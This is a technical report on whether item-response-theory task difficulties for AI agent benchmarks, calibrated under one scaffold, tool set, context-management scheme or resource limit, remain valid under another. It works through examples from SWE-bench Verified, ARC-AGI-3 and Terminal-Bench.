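# Do task difficulties calibrated with one agent scaffold, tool set or token budget hold for another?

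## What a calibrated agent task is, and what surrounds the model in a test

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it reads a task, calls a tool such as a command line or a browser, reads the output, and continues until it submits an answer or reaches its time or token limit. A grader marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Results are usually summarized as the share of tasks passed, which counts easy and hard tasks equally. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational and psychological testing, instead gives every task a difficulty and every agent an ability on the same scale. Estimating the task parameters from recorded runs is called calibration. An evaluator can then place a new agent on the scale by testing it on a small number of well-chosen tasks. But the recorded runs used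 a particular program around the model, a particular set of tools, and particular limits on time and tokens, so the estimated difficulties may reflect those conditions as well as the tasks.

### One coding task, taken apart

Django is a Python framework for building websites. When a login request arrived without a username or password, its `authenticate()` function used to query the database anyway and run the slow password-hashing step. Augustin reported this on Django's issue tracker, in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, and suggested stopping early if either value was missing. The issue is now a task, django-11451, in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that, according to SWE-bench, human annotators checked for clarity and solvability. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the repair. According to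 Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a fix passes only if the failing tests now succeed and no working test breaks.

The model itself only turns text into text. The *scaffold* is the program around it, which builds the prompts, offers the tools, carries out the model's commands, feeds the output back and decides whether to retry. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of coding agents, counts 100 lines of Python in mini-SWE-agent, a common scaffold that gives the model a single tool, the bash command line. The *harness* is the test system outside the agent. It starts a container (an isolated software environment) with the old Django code inside, enforces time and resource limits, and runs the tests at the end. The *inference budget* is the limit on the tokens, steps, time, money, reasoning effort or attempts the agent may use. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope defaults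 to 250 steps per task and 60 seconds per command for a smaller version of this benchmark, while Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation allows 2 million uncached tokens per task.

A *configuration* is one fixed combination of all this except the model, and an agent is a model run in a configuration. If someone cuts the step limit from 250 to 30, a different agent is attempting django-11451, even though the model's weights and the issue text haven't changed.

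The literature uses "scaffold" and "harness" loosely. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the scaffolding (prompts, tool descriptions, memory) from the harness (the loop that calls the model and decides when to stop), but notes that many products call both together a harness. Anthropic treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms and uses "evaluation harness" for the test system. The latter use comes from software engineering, where a test harness is the set of scripts and stand-in components that runs code under observation, as *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) explains. *MedicalHarness* (2026) has the most exact definition. It defines a harness as three procedures, which select what the model sees, execute its actions and end the run, and an agent as the model and harness together. This report calls that kind of harness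 a scaffold. Two papers that report a "harness effect" may therefore have varied quite different things, so it's worth checking what each one changed.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest IRT model is the one-parameter or Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta - b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the agent's ability and b the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. Rearranging gives

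$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - b$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, measured in logits. Each extra logit of ability multiplies those odds by about 2.72. An agent passes a task 73% of the time if its ability is one logit above the task's difficulty, 88% if it is two logits above, and 27% if it is one logit below.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted this model to runs from 17 agent benchmarks, with the average ability set to zero. They estimated a difficulty of −2.35 for django-11451 and 2.58 for django-14725. With those estimates, the formula gives an agent of average ability a 91% chance of passing the first task and a 7% chance of passing the second. For an agent one logit better, the chances are 97% and 17%. The actual pass rate on django-11451 was only 72%, which can happen because a raw pass rate depends on which agents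 attempted the task. The model is fitted to separate a task's difficulty from the ability of the agents that attempted it.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for how steeply the chance of success rises near the task's difficulty:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Take two invented tasks of equal difficulty, one with a = 0.5 and one with a = 2. An agent one logit above them passes the first 62% of the time and the second 88%. An agent one logit below passes them 38% and 12% of the time, so a result on the second task separates the two agents much better. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third parameter, a floor for questions that weak models sometimes get right by luck. With the floor at zero, the formula is the two-parameter model. A lucky guess is unlikely to produce a patch that passes unit tests, so a floor matters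 less for coding agents.

None of these scales has a natural zero. Only the difference θ − b enters the formula, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no predicted probability. Krsteski and Meyer centre the abilities at zero, but another team could centre the difficulties instead. In the two-parameter model the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every θ and b while halving every a leaves the predictions unchanged. An ability of 1.3 from one calibration therefore has no meaning on another calibration's scale until the two scales are linked. For the same reason, if a new time limit made every task one logit harder, the results would look exactly as if every agent had become one logit weaker.

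### How an adaptive test picks its tasks

Some results carry more news than others. If an agent is nearly certain to pass a task, watching it pass teaches the evaluator almost nothing. Fisher information puts a number on this: it is the square of the slope of the success curve at the agent's ability, divided by p(1−p), where p is the chance of success. In the Rasch model the slope is itself p(1−p), so the information is simply

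$$I(\theta) = p(1-p)$$

and in the two-parameter model it is $a^2p(1-p)$. The Rasch value peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and drops to 0.09 at 90%. Information adds up over tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 logits therefore takes about 45 tasks on which the agent has an even chance, or 124 tasks that it passes 90% of the time.

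An adaptive test uses this to choose each next task. The version for coding agents in Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), *Agent Psychometrics*, starts with a guess at the new agent's ability, runs the task with the most information at that guess, updates the guess, and repeats. In an invented example with the Rasch model, the starting guess is 0, with a standard deviation of 2 logits, and each update moves to the most probable ability given the starting guess and the results so far.

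1. The most informative task has difficulty 0. The agent passes. The estimate rises to 1.04, and the uncertainty falls from 2 to 1.50.
2. The best remaining task now has difficulty 1.0. The agent fails, the estimate drops to 0.33, and the uncertainty is 1.18.
3. The next task has difficulty 0.3. The agent passes, which brings the estimate to 0.84 with an uncertainty of 1.03.

Li and colleagues stop the test once the standard error falls below a preset threshold, with a minimum of 30 questions and a maximum of 500. After the first question, they draw each one at random from the five most informative, to avoid overusing one kind of item. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 5,600 ordinary questions with no agents involved, 41 questions gave an ability estimate within 0.157 of the full-set estimate on average. Ge and colleagues tried their version on SWE-bench Verified with 30 model-and-scaffold pairs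 held out of the calibration. Their starting guess, built from the past results of each model and each scaffold, was off by 0.79 logits on average before any task had run. Random selection from a vague starting guess needed about 10 tasks to get that close. The methods had converged by around 40 tasks, so careful selection helped most in very short tests. Every model and scaffold in that trial also appeared elsewhere in the calibration data, which made the test easier.

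Every update treats the difficulties as known. Suppose that in step 2 above the agent had the right fix, but the new harness stopped the test command after 60 seconds and the old one did not. The estimate would still fall by 0.7 logits, because the calculation does not account for the time limit.

### What reuse saves, and what the rows contain

Full runs are expensive. Ge and colleagues put the average SWE-bench Verified run at $350–500. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts with 9 models on 9 benchmarks. Even that sum, as Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, points out, paid for at most two scaffolds per benchmark and one run of each combination. Prices now vary enormously. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard of September 2026 the cost per task runs from $0.01 to $4.00, which comes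 to between $5 and $2,000 for all 500 tasks. For the cheapest models there is little money to save. (Vals has also stopped running the benchmark on new models, because the best score is 97%. SWE-bench Verified still serves well as an illustration, less well as a yardstick for the strongest models.)

Safety evaluations raise the total cost of testing because developers repeat them over many models and over checkpoints, the saved versions of one model during training. These evaluations include coding benchmarks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the benchmark as part of the Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for tracking dangerous capabilities, in which autonomous software engineering counted towards the risk level for model autonomy. A developer testing 20 checkpoints in 3 configurations at $400 a run would spend $24,000 on full runs. Adaptive tests of 45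 tasks would cost about $2,200 in total, provided the chosen tasks cost no more than the rest. But if each configuration needed its own calibration, using even just ten agents for each would add $12,000, which is more than half of the saving.

There is good reason to reuse an old calibration, but the data behind it make this a problem. A calibration starts from a response matrix, a table with a row for each test-taker, a column for each task, and a 1 or 0 for each result. Each row in a school exam is a pupil, while in most agent calibrations it is a model together with a scaffold. Krsteski and Meyer's main data set has 497 such rows, built from 216 models and 90 scaffolds. That is under 3% of the 19,440 possible pairs, or about 2.3 rows per model, so most of the comparisons that could separate a model's effect from its scaffold's are missing. They acknowledge that the fitted ability may therefore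 partly reflect how good the scaffold and its tools are, and that the fitted difficulty may partly reflect how feasible or familiar the task is and how strictly it is graded.

Feasibility and strictness depend partly on the harness. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks because the others had problems such as tests that need network access or clashing software versions. If a harness cannot run a task's test, no agent passes, and a calibration from those runs would rate the task as extremely hard. The two Django tasks also have flaws. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. According to Krsteski and Meyer, OpenAI flagged django-14725 for information missing from the prompt and discussed django-11451 as a case of contamination, meaning that the answer may have been in models' training data. The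 difficulty values of 2.58 and −2.35 partly reflect these flaws.

The same model can score differently under different scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro under a standardized scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. On SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark, Vals AI's figures for the later Claude Opus 4.8 are lower under Claude Code (85.8%) than under mini-SWE-agent (88.6%). That gap is only 14 tasks and may be partly chance. It is also hard to attribute to the scaffold alone, because the mini-SWE-agent runs cost nearly three times as much per task and took four times as long.

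Using the same scaffold for every model, as SWE-bench does on its bash-only leaderboard, makes the comparison between models fairer, but the task difficulties still depend on that scaffold. A calibration from that leaderboard gives the difficulty of django-11451 for agents whose only tool is bash.

Writing m for the model, c for the configuration and j for the task, the two-parameter model in full is

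$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a_{jc}(\theta_{mc} - b_{jc}))$$

with $b_{jc} = b_j + \gamma_{jc}$, where γ is the part of a change in difficulty that differs from task to task. Reusing a calibration means dropping the c from a and b. When do difficulties and discriminations from one configuration still give the right chances of success, and so the right abilities, in another?

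## Which changes a reused calibration can survive

An old calibration still works in a new configuration if the change makes every task harder or easier by the same amount, but not if it affects some tasks more than others. A new configuration can alter a task's success curve in four ways, and a real change may combine them. In the formulas below, θ is the agent's ability in the old configuration, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are task j's discrimination and difficulty in that configuration.

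| Change | Chance of success in the new configuration | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift | $\sigma(a_j(\theta - b_j - \delta_c))$ | A vaguer system prompt makes every task 0.5 logits harder |
| Task-specific shift | $\sigma(a_j(\theta - b_j - \gamma_{jc}))$ | The agent loses its browser, and only the tasks that need online documentation get harder |
| Changed discrimination | $\sigma(a_{jc}(\theta - b_j))$ | A search tool returns different results on each run, so luck matters more on the tasks that use it |
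| Ceiling | $d_{jc}\,\sigma(a_j(\theta - b_j))$ | The harness blocks a network connection that a task's test needs, so no agent can pass |

The ceiling d is the highest chance of success a perfect agent could reach on a task, and it is zero if no agent can pass. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a ceiling in its model of coding agents and treats it as a property of the task and the harness.

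### A uniform shift looks like a change in ability

The formula for a uniform shift allows a simple rearrangement:

$$a_j(\theta - b_j - \delta_c) = a_j((\theta - \delta_c) - b_j)$$

If a time limit makes every task one logit harder, an agent of ability 1.3 passes each task exactly as often as an agent of ability 0.3 did without the limit. More data won't separate a harder test from a weaker agent, because both predict the same results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, state the general version for two groups of test-takers. Adding a constant $c$ to the ability gap between the groups, and subtracting $a_jc$ from the group effect on each item's log-odds, where $a_j$ is the item's discrimination, leaves the distribution of results unchanged. With at least three items and very large groups, this is the only ambiguity in their model,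 which holds discriminations fixed across the groups.

An adaptive test still runs normally after such a shift. It places the agent near 0.3 and gives it tasks whose old difficulties are near 0.3, which the agent has an even chance of solving under the new limit. The standard error is also correct. But the meaning of θ changes, because 0.3 now describes the model together with its tighter time limit.

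In the two-parameter model, "the same amount" means the same amount on the ability scale. Raising difficulty by one logit lowers the log-odds of success by 0.5 on a task with discrimination 0.5, and by 2 on a task with discrimination 2. A change that lowered the log-odds by 1 on both tasks would raise their difficulties by 2 and 0.5, so it would be partly task-specific. The scale's unit is arbitrary, so it is also harmless to multiply all difficulties by some factor and divide all discriminations by it, as Wallin and Huang (2026) describe in *Differential Item Functioning*. A real change of tools is unlikely to rescale every task by the same factor.

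The results show how task difficulties change relative to one another. Wallin and Huang give an example with five Rasch items, of which three have the same difficulty in two groups, the fourth is 0.6 logits easier for the second group, and the fifth is 0.8 easier. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the fifth item is unchanged will overestimate the second group's ability by 0.8 logits and conclude that the first three items are 0.8 harder for that group and the fourth is 0.2 harder. Both accounts fit any data equally well. They agree only on relative changes, such as the fifth item becoming 0.8 logits easier relative to the first three. Identifying which items changed requires a further assumption, such as that most of them stayed the same, and statistical tests for changed difficulty depend on such an assumption.

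### A scaffold can suit one model better without changing the tasks

Ge and colleagues model coding agents by adding an ability for the model and an ability for the scaffold:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - b_j)$$

Here each scaffold causes a uniform shift that is the same size for every model. Real scaffolds may suit some models better than others. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports runs on 15 retail customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 11 tasks with both a tool-calling scaffold and a few-shot scaffold, while Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 10 with the first and 8 with the second. With one attempt per task, chance could easily explain a drop of two. If the scaffold change had a larger and repeatable difference in effect between the models, that would be a model-by-scaffold interaction.

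Such an interaction can reverse a ranking of models without changing the task difficulties. Suppose model A has ability 1 with scaffold X and 0 with scaffold Y, model B has the opposite, and two tasks have difficulties 0 and 1. Model A passes the tasks 73% and 50% of the time with X, and 50% and 27% of the time with Y. Model B has the same pass rates with the scaffolds swapped. The second task is one logit harder than the first in all four combinations of model and scaffold, so one set of difficulties fits all four, as long as each combination has its own ability θ, as in most agent calibrations.

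Interactions that involve the task are the ones that break a calibration. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, split the log-odds of success into separate contributions. With the scaffold as the configuration c, their equation is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (\mu + u_m + u_c + u_{mc}) + (u_j + u_{jc} + u_{jm})$$

Nothing in the first bracket depends on the task, so all of it can go into $\theta_{mc}$, including the model-by-scaffold interaction $u_{mc}$. In the second bracket, $u_j$ is the task's general easiness, or $-b_j$, and $u_{jc}$ is the task-by-scaffold interaction, or $-\gamma_{jc}$. If this interaction is large, the old difficulties are wrong under the new scaffold, whichever model is used.

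The last term, $u_{jm}$, covers tasks that suit particular models, and it can make predictions wrong even if the configuration never changes. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from ordinary questions, without agents. Two models of 70 billion parameters differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, yet one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. The test procedure can add to such effects. For example, a model that tends to answer "A" gains only on questions where A is correct. In a separate comparison of 18 models, which option was correct was more strongly linked to which models got the item right when the evaluator scored option letters instead of the options' text.

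A task might also suit a model only under one particular scaffold. Hardy and colleagues can't separate this three-way effect from chance, because their data rarely contain repeated runs of the same task, model and scaffold.

An evaluator can't tell from total scores which kind of interaction took place, and needs results for individual tasks from several models. If the two τ-bench tasks Haiku lost were close to the limit of its ability, a lower θ for Haiku with that scaffold explains the loss. If the few-shot prompt makes those two tasks harder for every model, their difficulties have changed.

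### How large an error the old difficulties cause

Suppose an evaluator keeps the old difficulties $b_j$ when the true ones are $b_j + \gamma_j$. In the Rasch model, the maximum-likelihood estimate of ability, $\hat\theta$, is the value at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. Replacing the actual number with its average over many runs gives

$$\sum_j \sigma(\theta - b_j - \gamma_j) = \sum_j \sigma(\hat\theta - b_j)$$

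The left side is what the agent really achieves, and the right side is what the old calibration predicts for an agent of ability $\hat\theta$. Write $p_j = \sigma(\theta - b_j)$ for the old chance of success and $w_j = p_j(1-p_j)$ for the slope of the success curve at that point. For small shifts, each term on the left is about $p_j - w_j\gamma_j$, and each term on the right is about $p_j + w_j(\hat\theta - \theta)$. The $p_j$ cancel, which leaves

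$$\hat\theta - \theta \approx -\frac{\sum_j w_j\gamma_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

So the error is minus the weighted average of the shifts over the tasks the agent attempted, and shifts in opposite directions can cancel. Tasks the agent has an even chance of solving weigh most. In the two-parameter model, the weights become $a_j^2p_j(1-p_j)$, the Fisher information. An adaptive test favors tasks with high weights, so the tasks it is most likely to select are also those where an unnoticed shift affects the error most.

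A hypothetical agent with a browser has a 50% chance of passing each task in a bank of 500. Without the browser, 10% of the tasks become 1.5 logits harder, and its chance on those falls to 18%. The adaptive test happens to draw 8 of its 20 tasks from that group, so the agent now passes 37% of the 20 on average, and its estimated ability falls by 0.52 logits. (The approximation gives 0.60 because it is less accurate for shifts as large as 1.5 logits.) On the full bank, the agent would pass 46.8% of tasks, and the estimate would fall by only 0.13 logits. The short test therefore predicts about 186 passes on the full bank, when the agent would achieve about 234.

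Adding more tasks in the same mix reduces the standard error but not this error. With 20 tasks that each have a 50% chance of success, the standard error is 0.45, so an error of 0.52 is hard to distinguish from sampling noise. With 200 such tasks, the standard error falls to 0.14, but the error is still 0.52.

Ceilings on success rates are harder to correct for, because their effect depends on the agent. If 2 of 20 tasks become impossible, the estimated ability of an agent that used to pass each task 50% of the time falls by 0.20 logits. For an agent that used to pass each task 90% of the time, it falls by 0.75 logits, because that agent's failures are much less likely under the old calibration. Partial ceilings cause the same problem. If the test machine crashes in 20% of runs, the success rate can't exceed 80% (d = 0.8). A task of difficulty 0 then looks 0.4 logits harder for an agent of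 ability 0 and 2.7 logits harder for an agent of ability 4, so no single corrected difficulty fits both.

When the discrimination of tasks changes, the error in an agent's estimated ability depends on how far their difficulty is from its true ability. For example, if the discrimination of tasks of difficulty 0 falls from 1 to 0.5, an agent of ability 2 goes from passing 88% of them to passing 73%, which corresponds to an ability of 1 under the old calibration. An adaptive test avoids much of this bias by moving on to harder tasks, because at difficulty 2 the agent passes half the tasks whatever their discrimination. But if the discrimination of those tasks has also halved, each provides only a quarter of the old information, and the test's reported standard error will be too small.

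### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists ran into this problem when they gave one test to different groups of people. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defines measurement invariance as

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

where x is the set of results, w the trait that the test measures, v the group, and F the probability distribution. Once the trait is known, the group gives no further information about the results. For agents, v is the configuration. Whether a uniform shift violates the definition depends on what w stands for. If it is the ability of the whole agent, the shift is part of w and invariance holds. If w is the ability of the model alone, the same shift breaks it.

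Meredith also distinguishes levels of invariance for continuous scores. All of them require equal factor loadings, meaning that each score responds to the trait equally strongly in every group. For pass-or-fail tasks, this roughly corresponds to equal discriminations. *Strong* invariance also requires that group differences in average scores come entirely from the trait, which rules out task-specific shifts. *Strict* invariance further requires that the variation in each score from sources other than the trait be equal across groups. This last condition matters for agents because extra randomness in a task flattens its success curve, which appears as a lower discrimination in pass-or-fail results. Meredith therefore claims, without a formal proof, that one model of the success curves holds in every group only if the scores underlying the passes and failures are strictly invariant.

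The term "uniform bias" can be misleading here. *Contingency Table Models for Assessing Item Bias* (Mellenbergh, 1982) distinguishes uniform from non-uniform item bias. Bias is uniform when an item favours one group equally at every level of ability. The term describes a single item, so a task-specific shift γ is uniform bias even though the shift differs between tasks. A changed discrimination is non-uniform bias.

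Psychologists disagree about how much invariance a comparison needs. Wu, Li and Zumbo consider strict invariance necessary, including when the same people take a test at different times. In *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993) compared mood ratings on five adjectives from 540 students in Minnesota and 598 in Nanjing. Four adjectives had similar loadings in the two groups, but "distressed" had a loading of 1.10 in Minnesota and 1.57 in Nanjing. They argue that groups can still be compared on one scale when some items differ like this, a condition they call partial invariance. The equivalent for agents is to keep the old parameters for the unaffected tasks and give the browser tasks new ones. That seems reasonable if the evaluator knows which tasks are affected, but much riskier if not.

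### What each use of the test requires

Ranking agents within one new configuration requires the least invariance. A uniform shift in difficulty changes all their estimates equally, so their order stays the same. If the agents all attempt the same tasks, even wrong difficulties leave the Rasch ranking unchanged, because it depends only on how many tasks each agent passes. An adaptive test gives agents different tasks, so wrong difficulties can change the ranking. Of two equally able agents without a browser, one might receive 8 browser tasks out of 20 and the other 2. Their estimates would fall by 0.52 and 0.13 logits, putting the second agent 0.39 logits ahead despite their equal ability. For an adaptive test to rank agents correctly, the weighted average of γ therefore has to be about the same over each agent's tasks. Full strong invariance would guarantee that, but it isn't necessary.

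An evaluator ranking configurations must decide whether to rank complete agents or the underlying models. Someone choosing a product to deploy wants to rank complete agents, so the result should include a scaffold's general advantage and any good fit between model and scaffold. For someone ranking models, that fit is a source of error, as Hardy and colleagues point out. Comparing model A in one scaffold with model B in another then requires an estimate of what each scaffold contributes and, if model-by-scaffold interactions are large, runs of both models in several scaffolds. For either kind of ranking, the task-specific shifts must average out similarly over the tasks each agent attempts. Otherwise, the apparent effect of a configuration will depend on which tasks are in the test.

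A short test can predict a full score if the changed tasks have the same weight in it as in the whole bank. With 2 browser tasks out of 20, the test in the example above would correctly predict a score of 46.8%, even though a tenth of the bank has the wrong difficulty. The prediction is exact only because all the tasks started with the same chance of success. A uniform shift in difficulty doesn't harm predictions for the new configuration, but predicting the agent's score in the old configuration requires estimating the shift and removing it.

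Comparing an agent's ability with a fixed threshold is the most demanding use of a reused calibration. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any agent with an ability above 1.0, and the new time limit has lowered an agent's estimated ability from 1.3 to 0.3. The lower number is the right one if the rule concerns the agent as deployed and the deployed agent has the same time limit. But if the rule concerns what the model could do with more time, the developer would wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't need the safeguards. To correct the estimate, the developer would need to measure the shift by running some of the same models under both limits.

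Task-specific shifts can cause a wrong decision even when the right configuration is tested. If the short test and the full bank differ by 0.39 logits, as in the browser example, an agent that would score 1.2 on the full bank scores about 0.8 on the short test, and the developer skips the safeguards. This can happen even if the test ranks agents correctly. Hardy and colleagues make the same distinction for capability thresholds, noting that an evaluation can rank agents reliably while their scores are unreliable.

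## Recording the tools, limits and machine settings behind a calibration

Most changes to a configuration affect only some tasks. An evaluator can often predict which ones, but only with a record of the old configuration. Generally, a setting that removes something useful makes a task harder, and one that removes something every solution needs caps the success rate, often at zero.

### Tools and network access

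Blocking the network makes a task harder if online documentation would help and impossible if the agent has to download a package. Django-11451 needs neither, so its difficulty should barely change. Opening the network can make a task too easy. The Django repair, for example, is public, so an agent could look it up. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, gives models no extra tools by default and states any exception in its published configuration files. It rules out web search because a search could leak its private tasks.

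A code tool helps most where a program can do the hard part. The newest of these benchmarks, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games whose rules and goal the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a side experiment in which Astra could run its own code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols. A code tool would presumably help less in a game where the main difficulty is guessing the goal.

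More tools don't always help an agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a report from the software company Vercel that cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. So a calibration made with fewer tools won't necessarily overstate every task's difficulty.

### Context management

A scaffold can show the model the full history of a short task, but it has to drop or summarize part of the history of a long one. Changes in context management therefore mostly affect the difficulty of long tasks.

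OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found two such problems in ARC Prize's official setup. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarizes the older history instead of dropping it. The score of its GPT-5.6 Sol model on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. These scores don't separate the effects of the two changes. The changes probably affect different tasks, because lost reasoning can hurt from the second action onwards, while lost messages matter only in games long enough to reach the limit. OpenAI also stood to benefit from a higher score. According to The Decoder, ARC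 Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

ARC Prize now reports results for both kinds of scaffold, which it calls harnesses. Its "Standard harness" lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and its "Provider Adapter harness" preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second, at different reasoning-effort settings. At the maximum setting in both, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the scaffold accounts for nearly all of the gap. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $17,332 against $26,098.

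The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 was widely compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in its own coverage, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The example shows how badly a missing configuration label can mislead readers. ARC-AGI-3 scores measure how few actions an agent needs compared with humans, so neither figure is a pass rate and the gap can't be converted into logits. An IRT calibration would need the pass-or-fail result for each level of each game.

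### When an agent passes almost everything

The Astra results also show that scores differ little between settings when a test has become too easy. Across six reasoning-effort settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and three other new models above 97%.

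Under the Rasch model, the Fisher information from a pass-or-fail task is p(1−p), where p is the agent's chance of success in the configuration now in use. Suppose a task had difficulty 2 in the old configuration, so an agent of ability 2 had an even chance and the information was 0.25. If better context management raises that chance to 99%, the information falls to 0.0099, regardless of the old difficulty. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 logits would then take about 1,100 such tasks instead of 45.

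An adaptive test can reveal the problem if every task became easier by the same amount, because the ability estimate rises until no task in the bank is hard enough and the standard error stays large. If only some tasks became easier, the test keeps selecting them based on their old difficulties and counts up to 0.25 of information for each when the true value is 0.0099, so the reported standard error is too small.

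Ceilings have a similar effect at lower pass rates. With no lucky guesses, the information formula that Duan and colleagues use becomes

$$I = \frac{a^2\,p\,(d-p)^2}{d^2(1-p)}$$

where d is the ceiling. With d = 1 this is the usual $a^2p(1-p)$. Now take a task with a = 1 whose container crashes at random in 20% of runs, so that d = 0.8, and an agent that passes it 79% of the time. Without the ceiling, a 79% pass rate would give an information value of 0.17. With it, the value is 0.0006, because nearly all of this agent's failures are crashes. An evaluator who doesn't know about the crashes would consider the task quite informative.

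### Stopping rules and time limits

A run ends when the agent submits, gives up or reaches a limit, and scaffolds handle these endings differently. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* ran an experiment with three scaffolds. The simplest accepted empty patches, and the other two rejected them. An empty patch can't fix anything, so rejecting it gives the agent another chance on tasks where it would otherwise have stopped too early. This makes those tasks easier without changing the difficulty of the rest.

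The effect of a time limit depends on what it interrupts. If a project's tests take 90 seconds and the harness stops every command after 60, the task is harder because the agent can't check its work, but it can still submit a correct fix. If the same limit applies to the final grading, no agent can pass. A limit on the whole run mainly affects tasks with slow builds or long computations, and it is stricter when the model responds slowly. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) mentions that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the model service was slower when busy, although Anthropic didn't measure this formally. Two laboratories with the same 30-minute limit may therefore give their agents different amounts of time to work.

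Timeouts can also remove data. ARC Prize sometimes publishes no result for a reasoning-effort setting because repeated timeouts prevent the run from finishing, and this happens more often at higher effort. A calibration that includes only finished runs may leave out the conditions in which a task takes longest.

### Memory and processor limits

Anthropic's experiment is the most direct evidence on machine settings. It used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, each with a recommended amount of memory and processor capacity. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

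The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced the recommended resources. A container has two settings, the resources it is guaranteed and the limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's provider allowed such spikes.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from strict enforcement (1x) to no cap, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks.

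| Change in resources | Infrastructure error rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1x to 3x | 5.8% to 2.1% (p < 0.001) | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| 3x to uncapped | 2.1% to 0.5% | Up almost 4 percentage points |
| 1x to uncapped | 5.8% to 0.5% | Up 6 percentage points (p < 0.01) |

Up to 3x, the extra memory mostly turned crashes into ordinary failures. Anthropic found that most runs that crashed at 1x were not on track to solve the task anyway. Above 3x, successes rose faster than crashes fell, because the agent could now use approaches that needed a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites. Results improved markedly on tasks such as `rstan-to-pystan` and `compile-compcert`.

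Strict limits ruled out some approaches. On `bn-fit-modify`, a statistics task, some models begin by installing the standard Python data-science packages and run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The same limit can therefore make the task impossible for one model's usual approach and no harder for another's. A single corrected difficulty can't account for this, because the effect depends on a three-way interaction between model, task and configuration.

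The 6-point gain is an average that could come from very different changes in difficulty. If every task's pass rate rose from 50% to 56%, each task would be only 0.24 logits easier, and the old calibration would still roughly hold. If the whole gain came from a tenth of the tasks, their pass rates would have risen by 60 points, for example from 20% to 80%, or 2.8 logits, and the old calibration would be badly wrong for them. Anthropic's account of the mechanism suggests that the gain was concentrated in this way.

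The effect is probably smaller on other coding benchmarks. In a test on 227 SWE-bench problems with 10 attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several of its own models but varied in size, and it hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. Strict limits might still lower a stronger model's score, even though the score was flat between 1x and 3x, because a stronger model might have solved the tasks that crashed.

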